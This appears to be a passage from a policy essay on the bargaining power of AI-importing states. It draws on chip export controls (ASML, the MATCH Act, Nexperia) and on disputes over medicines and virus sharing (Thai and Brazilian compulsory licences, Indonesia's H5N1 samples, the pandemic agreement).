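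Japan's rule was broader but formally neutral, since it did not name China. Japan's economy ministry kept the decision on each licence. The government wanted to avoid a quarrel with China, a large customer that also supplies Japanese carmakers with critical minerals. Japan also protected much of its trade, since China still accounted for nearly half of Tokyo Electron's sales in early 2024.

### How much leverage ASML gave the Dutch

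Dylan, who formerly led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials and concluded that ASML had given the Netherlands little leverage on its own. The Dutch would not have imposed their controls when they did without American pressure. Washington could have used the direct product rule from the start, and one official called it a "pistol on the table". The former US officials said they had held back from using it mainly because Biden valued alliances, and partly because allies might redesign their products to avoid American parts, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

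Former officials who now think they should have moved faster have a reason to play down what they conceded, so their accounts deserve caution. Dylan discounts the slow introduction of the Dutch controls because the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, but the Dutch may have bargained for that timetable. Officials on both sides recognised that control of ASML mattered, and they credited the Dutch with a small, skilled team that worked closely with the company.

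Dylan's conclusion is still more convincing than the Dutch minister's claim, because the Netherlands would have had to threaten to stop EUV deliveries. That would badly hurt American chip companies, but it would wreck ASML, which spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and elsewhere in the EU. Washington could then retaliate through finance or military protection. Dylan proposes that a chokepoint gives leverage only if the stronger state cannot replace it, would lose more than the weaker state from a cut-off, and cannot force the weaker state to give in by escalating. The Netherlands clearly met only the first condition.

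Dependence on foreign AI vendors probably had almost nothing to do with the Dutch concessions. ChatGPT came out after the first American request, and losing it in 2023 would have affected few Dutch ministries. The Netherlands depended on American parts and, with a war in Ukraine, on American protection, and its own view of China had hardened. The bargaining would be harder for the Netherlands today, because Washington could also threaten to withdraw access to frontier models.

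### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match US limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The department once chose not to use the direct product rule against allies, and the act would remove that discretion.

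The Dutch government wants the bill scrapped, or at least narrowed. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that it went "too far", partly because it covers technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). This suggests he would object less to limits on tools for AI chips. He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, and if it passes he will ask Washington not to enforce it. The Netherlands would also consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

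Servicing matters nearly as much as new sales. ASML's engineers work in customers' factories and learn some repairs only by experience, so a Chinese factory that lost them would gradually lose output. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) describes a version of the act under which ASML could no longer service machines it had already sold in China. Negotiators softened this to require American permission, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Under that requirement, Washington could still decide how long China's older machines keep working.

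Estimates of how much the bill would cost ASML vary. China provided nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects it to provide about a fifth in 2026. JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because of the bill. In October IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of sales were at risk, or about a quarter of 2025 revenue. JP Morgan's estimate may be lower because the bank expects sales elsewhere to replace some of the loss. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the limits would also make Chinese companies build rival machines sooner. This is plausible, but ASML has a commercial interest in opposing the limits.

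The Netherlands first tried cooperation, signing up to Pax Silica in June in the hope of convincing Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no more restrictions. The bill kept advancing, and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive strengthened support for it. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego then said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch have also called it too broad, so their lobbying may have helped, but American companies and legislators had their own reasons to want changes.

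Japan faces the same deadline, and the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Japan was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, but that did not exempt it either.

### Nexperia and the Chinese cut-off

The Dutch government acted first in a dispute with China over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use by the billion, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. On 30 September 2025, economy minister Vincent Karremans used a 1952 law to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, because he feared Wingtech would move technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court also suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

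On 4 October China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. About 70% of the company's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, which assembles and tests chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Within weeks Honda had stopped a car factory in Mexico and Volkswagen was warning of shortages. China began to allow exports again after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. He had legal authority over the head office, but China controlled a necessary step in producing the chips. The United States and China did much to determine when shipments resumed.

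American pressure may also have shaped the decision to act. Washington had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in 2024 and extended the restrictions to subsidiaries the day before Karremans's order. Court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. Karremans denied acting at Washington's request.

Nexperia remains divided. The European side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese side found other suppliers. Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million, but Wingtech replied that the ruling had no effect there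 (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

Each side held something the other needed. Within a year, the Chinese side had largely replaced what it was missing, because many companies make simple transistors. A Dutch hospital that lost access to a frontier model would have fewer alternatives.

### Proposals to trade supply for access or safety

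Several writers have proposed that states with chokepoints use them to secure their supply of AI. The simplest proposal, from Chatham House, is a contract in which states offer frontier companies a specialised capability in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing. Chatham House also wants governments to be able to block foreign takeovers, so that states keep control of the capability. However, a company's guarantee would not bind its government, and Anthropic could not have honoured one in June.

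In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht looks for a contribution valuable enough to give an allied great power a reason to share its best security-related models, and to prevent it from simply exploiting the smaller state's dependence. ASML shows how hard the second condition is to meet. Few contributions could be more valuable than its EUV machines, yet Washington still has more ways to hurt the Netherlands than the reverse.

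guywj accepts that ASML yielded almost no leverage but thinks a coalition might do better. The blogger takes up a sketch by Judith Dada, who would combine ASML with South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. Washington would find it harder to punish all of them, and the attempt would cost far less than building a frontier laboratory. guywj concedes that Washington might pick off the members one by one.

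Coalition members could also hurt one another. ASML's main EUV customers are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a Dutch halt to deliveries would affect American AI laboratories only after it had stopped South Korea's memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, from expanding. The coalition would have to compensate the two companies or persuade them to accept the loss, and Washington could offer South Korea better terms for staying out.

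A state that wanted safety commitments rather than access could grant export licences for EUV machines only if the chips' eventual buyers agreed to independent tests before training very large models. This would cover nearly every frontier developer, because nearly all of them rely on chips from a few factories. It might be legal, since EU export rules let member states add controls for public security. But ASML sells to chip factories, which sell to chip designers, which sell to cloud companies, which sell or rent to the developers. Each seller would have to enforce the condition on its buyers, and halting deliveries would also hurt phone and car makers.

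The Netherlands could more easily threaten to loosen its controls on China than to withhold machines from allies. Some people already want looser controls so that ASML can win more Chinese business, though Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, says the EU would first have to decide how closely to align with Washington. Using this threat to get safety rules would be self-defeating, because looser controls would give more developers access to advanced chips and leave fewer places where governments could check what they were doing. Washington could also use the direct product rule to block the sales.

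Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government appears to have asked for a safety commitment in return for its controls. They asked for time, sales and the right to issue their own licences, which fits the prediction that states use their leverage for economic goals. The January 2023 deal came before the first safety summit, so its negotiators had little reason to think of safety rules. The Dutch position in late 2026 is better evidence for this prediction, because by then ministers had seen the June order and were still asking mainly for relief for ASML.

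A smaller request would have a better chance. Washington can impose controls on its allies' companies, but it relies on Dutch and Japanese officials to examine shipments, question exporters and catch evasion. Those governments could make their help with the next round of compute controls conditional on early notice of model withdrawals or a share of American test results. The MATCH Act would weaken their bargaining position by making Washington's terms compulsory, though Washington would still need their customs officers to enforce those terms.

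### Stockpiled machines and hosted models

Chinese factories had months of warning before the Dutch controls took full effect, and they bought all the machines they could. A machine lasts for years with spare parts and maintenance. The 150 days in the MATCH Act would probably set off another rush to buy, and by then China may be closer to making its own machines.

Nobody can stockpile a hosted model, and the June order took effect within hours. In a dispute with Washington, a state with leverage in chipmaking would therefore be hurt before its own measures had much effect. If the United States cut off Dutch users and the Netherlands stopped EUV deliveries in reply, Dutch banks and hospitals would lose their model that evening, while American chip designers would still get chips from machines already running. The designers would feel the shortage when new factories could not open, perhaps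 a year or more later.

Withdrawing engineers or switching machines off would work faster. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. But TSMC would suffer first, and a Dutch government is unlikely to shut down Taiwan's most important company over a dispute about chatbots or even cyber-defence. To make a slower threat credible, the Netherlands would need models it could run without American permission until the shortage arrived.

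## Medicines: patents, virus samples and the pandemic agreement

A state that loses access to a medicine can often authorise a local firm to make it, but it cannot do this with a closed AI model. Governments that buy drugs and vaccines abroad have bargained with foreign suppliers for decades by overriding patents, withholding virus samples and, most recently, negotiating a pandemic treaty. Influenza monitoring is an international safety system that needs information from poor countries, so it is a rare example of what importing states can gain by refusing to cooperate with such a system.

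### Overriding patents

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) TRIPS agreement, which took effect in 1995, requires members to grant patents on medicines. It also allows compulsory licences, under which a government lets someone else make or import a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for a royalty. Poorer governments were afraid to use them. In 1999, Thais with HIV asked their government for a compulsory licence on the AIDS drug ddI, but the government feared the effect on trade, according to HISO, a Thai health information office.

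Developing countries got a clearer right to override drug patents in November 2001, at a WTO meeting in Doha. The United States and the European Union needed every member's consent to launch a new round of trade talks there, so African countries, Brazil and India could hold out for a statement on medicines. The resulting Doha Declaration affirmed that members may interpret TRIPS in a way that protects public health. It also left each member free to decide the grounds for a compulsory licence, in a passage quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *Brazil Takes Steps To Import Cheaper AIDS Drug Under Trade Law* (2007). The United States was badly placed to object because its health secretary had just threatened to override Bayer's patent on Cipro, an antibiotic used against anthrax, and Bayer had cut the price by almost half.

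Thailand licensed Merck's HIV drug efavirenz on 29 November 2006. On 26 January 2007 it added Abbott's HIV combination lopinavir/ritonavir and Sanofi-Aventis's heart drug clopidogrel, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Thailand Presents Report On Compulsory Licensing Experience* (2007). The government planned to import generic efavirenz while preparing to make its own, and it had not told Merck beforehand, as American diplomats reported in a cable that Scoop published as *Next Steps for Thailand's Compulsory License Bid*. The licence brought down the price of lopinavir/ritonavir by 75%, according to the MSF Access Campaign's *2006 Thailand begins issue compulsory licences*. (MSF is the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières.)

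Abbott retaliated in March 2007 by withdrawing its applications to register seven new medicines in Thailand. One was a version of lopinavir/ritonavir that needed no refrigeration, which made it much better suited to a hot country. A licence on the old version did not give Thailand access to the new one. In April the US trade representative put Thailand on a "priority watch list" of countries it considered weak on intellectual property, citing the licences among other complaints. That summer Thailand also lost duty-free entry to the United States for three products, including gold jewellery. Campaigners called this a punishment, but the US government said the exports no longer needed duty-free treatment.

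Despite the pressure, Thailand licensed four cancer drugs in January 2008. *The 10 burning questions* (2008), from Thailand's Ministry of Public Health, defends the licences as lawful and humanitarian. The health minister also asked for outside advice on using the TRIPS exceptions, and WHO's *Improving Access to Medicines in Thailand* describes the mission that followed. Abbott, meanwhile, had offered lopinavir/ritonavir at $1,000 per patient per year to Thailand and about 40 other countries, so other importers gained from a dispute they had stayed out of.

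Thailand still depended heavily on American trade in 2006, so dependence cannot explain why it issued the licences then but not in 1999. The Doha declaration had since strengthened its legal position, and trade talks with the United States had stalled in 2006, which left it with less to lose. The government that took power in the September coup had a health minister who strongly favoured generics, and Thailand was now paying for a public insurance scheme that covered most of the population.

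### Brazil and the Indian generic

Brazil had been threatening to license HIV drugs since at least 2001, when Merck cut the price of efavirenz by more than half. By 2007, nearly 65,000 of the 170,000 Brazilians on free HIV treatment were taking the drug, according to MSF's *Brazil, Thailand override big pharma patents*. The government declared efavirenz to be of public interest on 25 April, as Brazilian law required, and negotiated with Merck for a few more days. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed the licence on 4 May.

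Merck's last offer was a 30% discount, according to KFF Health News' *Brazil To Produce Generic Version of Merck’s Antiretroviral Efavirenz*. Brazil wanted the price Thailand was already paying, 65 cents a tablet, according to The Pharma Letter's *Brazil's Stocrin move will force down prices*. The South-North Development Monitor put generic offers at about 45 cents.

| Efavirenz in Brazil, 2007 | Per daily tablet | Per patient per year |
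|---|---|---|
| Merck's existing price | $1.57 | $580 |
| Merck's last offer | $1.10 | $400 |
| Brazil's request | $0.65 | about $240 |
| Indian generic | $0.45 | $165 |

The health ministry expected to save about $30 million a year, and $236.9 million by the time the patent expired in 2012. Merck (2007) said it was "profoundly disappointed", and the international drug industry's federation criticised a "confrontational approach". The US government does not appear to have imposed a trade penalty.

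Indian companies made the threat credible because they could legally export efavirenz. India granted no product patents on medicines until 2005, and efavirenz was old enough to be exempt from the new law. Without these companies, Brazil would have had to pay Merck's price or accept a gap in treatment. Although Brazil had government drug laboratories and efavirenz was a well-known drug, the country was still importing the Indian version in September 2008, 16 months after the licence, when it announced that its own production would begin.

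A legal right is much less useful to a state that has no supplier. Doha's negotiators left open how a country without a drug industry could use a compulsory licence, and in 2003 the WTO agreed that other countries could manufacture for it under strict conditions. Over the next two decades, only Rwanda imported medicine this way, from Canada. In the invented bargain, the Indian generic moved Brazil from the locked-in row to the row with a good alternative, which Doha alone would not have done.

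### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia interrupted a system for sharing influenza viruses that the World Health Organization (WHO) had coordinated for about 50 years. Countries sent samples to a few reference laboratories, which tracked how the virus was changing, and a WHO committee chose the strains for the next vaccine. Companies then made 250–300 million doses a year, mostly for people in rich countries, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007).

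Indonesia had more human cases of H5N1 bird flu than any other country. From July 2005 it sent samples to laboratories in the United States and Hong Kong. In late 2006 officials learned that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. WHO guidance said that reference laboratories should not pass samples on without the supplying country's permission. In January 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples (CIDRAP News, *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*, 2008). The government feared that companies would use its free samples to make vaccines it could not afford.

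Other states responded quickly but did not give Indonesia what it wanted. In March the United States and Japan promised $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build vaccine-making capacity. In May the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, asked the director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile and work out how to share vaccines fairly and at affordable prices. Indonesia released a few samples in September but did not change its position. In April 2008 the US health secretary, Mike Leavitt, accused it of wanting royalties. An adviser to the Indonesian health minister replied that the country wanted no money for the samples, only a system that would make pandemic vaccines available to developing nations, perhaps through bulk purchases or lower prices for poorer buyers (Taipei Times (2008)).

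Experts had complained for years that poor countries would get little pandemic vaccine, but *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) found that Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples was what changed the politics, and that the Assembly's resolution had shown that withholding samples was useful. Indonesia's leverage came from the outbreak rather than from its dependence on foreign vaccines, because the outbreak gave it samples that vaccine makers and disease monitors could not get elsewhere.

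Domestic politics also influenced the decision. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, became a popular nationalist figure and published a book suggesting that the United States might turn virus samples into weapons. *Avian influenza, ‘viral sovereignty’, and the politics of health security in Indonesia* (2014) warns against treating the decision as a typical case of a South-East Asian state putting sovereignty above almost everything else, because governments in the region invoke sovereignty selectively. A different minister facing the same vaccine shortage might well have kept sending the samples.

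### Was the refusal justified?

The strongest objection was that Indonesia was bargaining with other people's safety. H5N1 killed most of the people known to have caught it, and scientists needed recent samples to see whether it was becoming better at spreading between humans. Garrett and Fidler called Indonesia's refusal to share them "distressing and potentially dangerous". An outbreak that scientists missed would probably have killed Indonesians first, then people in neighbouring countries, most of which had no more vaccine than Indonesia did.

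Indonesian officials, including Supari, set out their defence in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). They wrote that most developing countries supported Indonesia's emphasis on sovereignty, transparency and equity. They also argued that foreign scientists had already broken the tradition of trust Indonesia was being asked to honour, by presenting results from Indonesian viruses without asking or by offering Indonesians co-authorship only when a paper was nearly finished.

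Neither camp's legal case was as strong as it claimed. WHO's revised health regulations, which took effect in June 2007, require states to report "public health information" but do not expressly require them to share samples. The American delegation read the regulations as requiring states to share viruses without preconditions, while Indonesia read them as covering only knowledge. Indonesia also relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over their genetic resources. Fidler found this unconvincing because the convention protects species that communities have cared for, whereas every government was trying to eradicate H5N1.

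Fidler's analysis also contains a possible compromise, in which countries would have a duty to share samples for risk assessment (tracking a virus and judging how dangerous it is) but could still bargain over the products that companies make from them. Indonesia briefly did something similar in 2006, when it stopped using foreign laboratories to confirm cases but still sent samples for risk assessment. If it had kept to that arrangement, it would have had a much stronger moral case but probably less leverage.

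### The 2011 influenza framework

In May 2011, after four years of talks, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share virus samples through WHO's laboratories, and a company that receives them must sign WHO's standard contract, *SMTA 2*. Under it, a maker of vaccines or antivirals chooses at least two commitments from a list. One is to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line, though WHO may agree on a figure between 5% and 20%. Others are to reserve a share at affordable prices or to license the technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

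WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that by December 2025 WHO had signed more than 100 of these contracts, which secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. Companies had also paid $350 million, and the programme had supported 86 countries. Some of that money pays for laboratories and surveillance, so a dispute over access also gave the safety system a new source of funds. Companies have so far only promised the vaccine, and no influenza pandemic has tested the contracts. Even if the companies deliver, 11% would be a small share for the countries where most people live.

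Both Indonesia's objection and the 2009 swine flu pandemic helped bring about the framework. The pandemic came in the middle of the negotiations, and rich states had already reserved most of the vaccine, which showed other governments what they could expect. The infectious-disease researcher Peter Horby said in *One world, one health* that Indonesia's objection had done some good by forcing people to think about fair sharing. The framework covers only influenza.

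Later cases show how quickly the leverage can disappear. In 2016 Brazilian law made it difficult for foreign researchers to get samples of the Zika virus. Once Zika reached Puerto Rico, a US territory, US government scientists could collect samples there, as *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* describes, and Brazil lost its leverage.

### The pandemic agreement

COVID-19 led WHO's members to try a similar exchange for all dangerous pathogens. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, a day after approving it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The abstainers included Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Iran and Russia. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026 and is not part of the agreement.

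Under Article 12 of the pandemic agreement ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), states would share samples and genetic sequences quickly. In return, during a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give WHO access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease as it made them, under a legally binding contract. It would donate at least 10% of its production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would donate at least five million and reserve about another five million.

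The negotiators postponed the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. In May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year to finish it, and they still had not done so in early December. The agreement opens for signature only once the Assembly adopts the annex, and takes effect 30 days after 60 countries ratify it (Xinhua's *WHO chief calls for deal on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system* (2026)).

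The Africa Group and the EU disagree mainly about when a company becomes bound to share. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026) compares their proposals. The Africa Group would keep samples and raw data with national or regional institutions, and companies would have to accept binding terms to use them. The EU would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. More than 80 states, mostly African countries and members of the Group for Equity bloc, had proposed standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and tempt users to bypass the system.

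Dependence explains only part of this split. The Group for Equity includes China, India and Brazil, all of which make vaccines, and India exports them in large quantities. These countries may want technology, or influence among developing countries. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* notes that Brazil's public investment in drug production gives it a stronger position than its laws alone would. (LMICs are low- and middle-income countries.) Namibia has similar laws but not the same drug industry.

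The importing states kept up their demands through the autumn. In September, nearly every regional bloc called for binding contracts (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). In October, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress after two weeks of talks that month (News.at 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*). The target is now the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

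James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, thinks the importing states are relying on the wrong source of leverage. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that a manufacturer can often get a pathogen or its sequence from another country, and that proving which sample it used may be impractical. He adds that restrictions hinder the scientists who develop vaccines. He would instead impose the duty to share when a company seeks authorisation to sell its product, because governments control that step whichever sample the company used.

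Pakistan's delegate answered this kind of argument in November, saying that finding a sequence somewhere was not the same as lawful, timely and traceable access. That is a good reason to want an orderly system, but it doesn't show that companies will pay to join one. Love's approach also has a weakness, because a small country that refuses to authorise a pandemic vaccine mostly harms its own patients. The threat would have to come from large markets or from many countries acting together.

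### Can a state copy a model like a pill?

For efavirenz, the patent was the main obstacle to a cheaper supply, because patents disclose their inventions and any competent chemist could make the molecule. The weights of a closed AI model, by contrast, are secret. If Indonesia issued a compulsory licence for Anthropic's Mythos, a company in Jakarta could legally run the model but would have no copy of it. If a vendor hosted the weights in Jakarta, officials could seize the machines, but the weights would probably be encrypted, and the vendor would not send its next model.

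Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to generic drugs, but developers decide which models to release. Generic drugs also stay useful for much longer than AI models. Efavirenz tablets made in 2012 worked as well as those made in 2007, whereas a five-year-old AI model would be nearly useless to a cyber-defence agency.

New vaccines resemble closed models more than pills do. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but no other company brought a copy of its vaccine to market before WHO declared the emergency over in 2023. They lacked Moderna's manufacturing knowledge, which a patent licence does not transfer. This helps explain why technology transfer was the last dispute in the 2025 pandemic agreement talks (Governing Pandemics Snapshot, 2025). The final text mostly provides for transfer "as mutually agreed". AI-importing states that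 want to build frontier models would likewise need willing help from a company that has built one.

Much as Abbott withdrew its new drugs from Thailand, an AI vendor angered by an importing country's policy can leave the old model running and withhold the next one. Anthropic reportedly withheld a new model from Britain's testers, whatever its reason. Thailand could bear the loss of Abbott's new drugs because older HIV drugs still kept people alive. Withholding new AI models would do more harm the faster AI improves.

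### What a safety regime needs from importers

AI incident reports most resemble virus samples. A Kenyan bank may be the first to notice that criminals are using a model to empty mobile-money accounts, and the developer may never learn of the thefts unless someone reports them. But a model behaves much the same wherever it runs, so other countries will often report the same flaw within weeks. Indonesia's viruses were valuable because they were circulating in Indonesia, whereas most AI incidents would be more like Zika after it reached Puerto Rico, when samples were available from more than one place.

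Importing states have little usage data to offer, because the vendor of a hosted model already has the records. The exceptions are open-weight models and disconnected installations, where only the user can see what the model did. Test sites are also easy to replace, since a developer refused by one hospital can approach another. Speakers of languages in which models are poorly tested are harder to find, so an institute that can check answers in Telugu or Kiswahili can offer something the international tests clearly lacked. A developer could still hire such speakers itself, so this expertise is probably enough to earn a place in designing the tests but not guaranteed access to a frontier model.

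Market access is the only item on this list that a vendor cannot get from somebody else. The EU already uses it, and Love's argument suggests that smaller states should focus on it too. African or South-East Asian governments could agree to buy only models whose developers hand over test results and report serious failures. They would not need to prove where a model's training data came from or withhold safety information. Their market is much smaller than Europe's, and vendors short of computing power might not mind losing it, but public contracts are one of the few things these governments fully control.

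### Would withholding AI safety information be defensible?

Suppose Kenya's cyber agency found that a mobile-money fraud worked through a popular American model, and refused to explain how until Washington let it use the best model for defence. The fraud would continue in Kenya and probably spread to Uganda and Tanzania, while the developer would be somewhat embarrassed. Kenya would be risking more, relative to what it could expect to gain, than Indonesia did when it withheld virus samples, because Washington could wait for another country to report the problem.

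Kenya could argue, as Indonesia did, that it was being asked to supply a system whose benefits went elsewhere. It could add that producer states keep safety information to themselves, since four days after issuing the June order, Washington had not officially explained it to Japan. These are fair complaints, but Kenya's silence would mostly harm the citizens of other importing states, who are not responsible for either problem.

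Fidler's distinction between assessing a risk and profiting from the remedy would work better. A state would share any warning of a current danger immediately and without conditions. It could then charge for help improving a vendor's product, such as thousands of labelled fraud attempts in Kiswahili or staff to test the next version, and could ask for early access to defensive models in return. The vendor might decline, but asking would not make anyone less safe.
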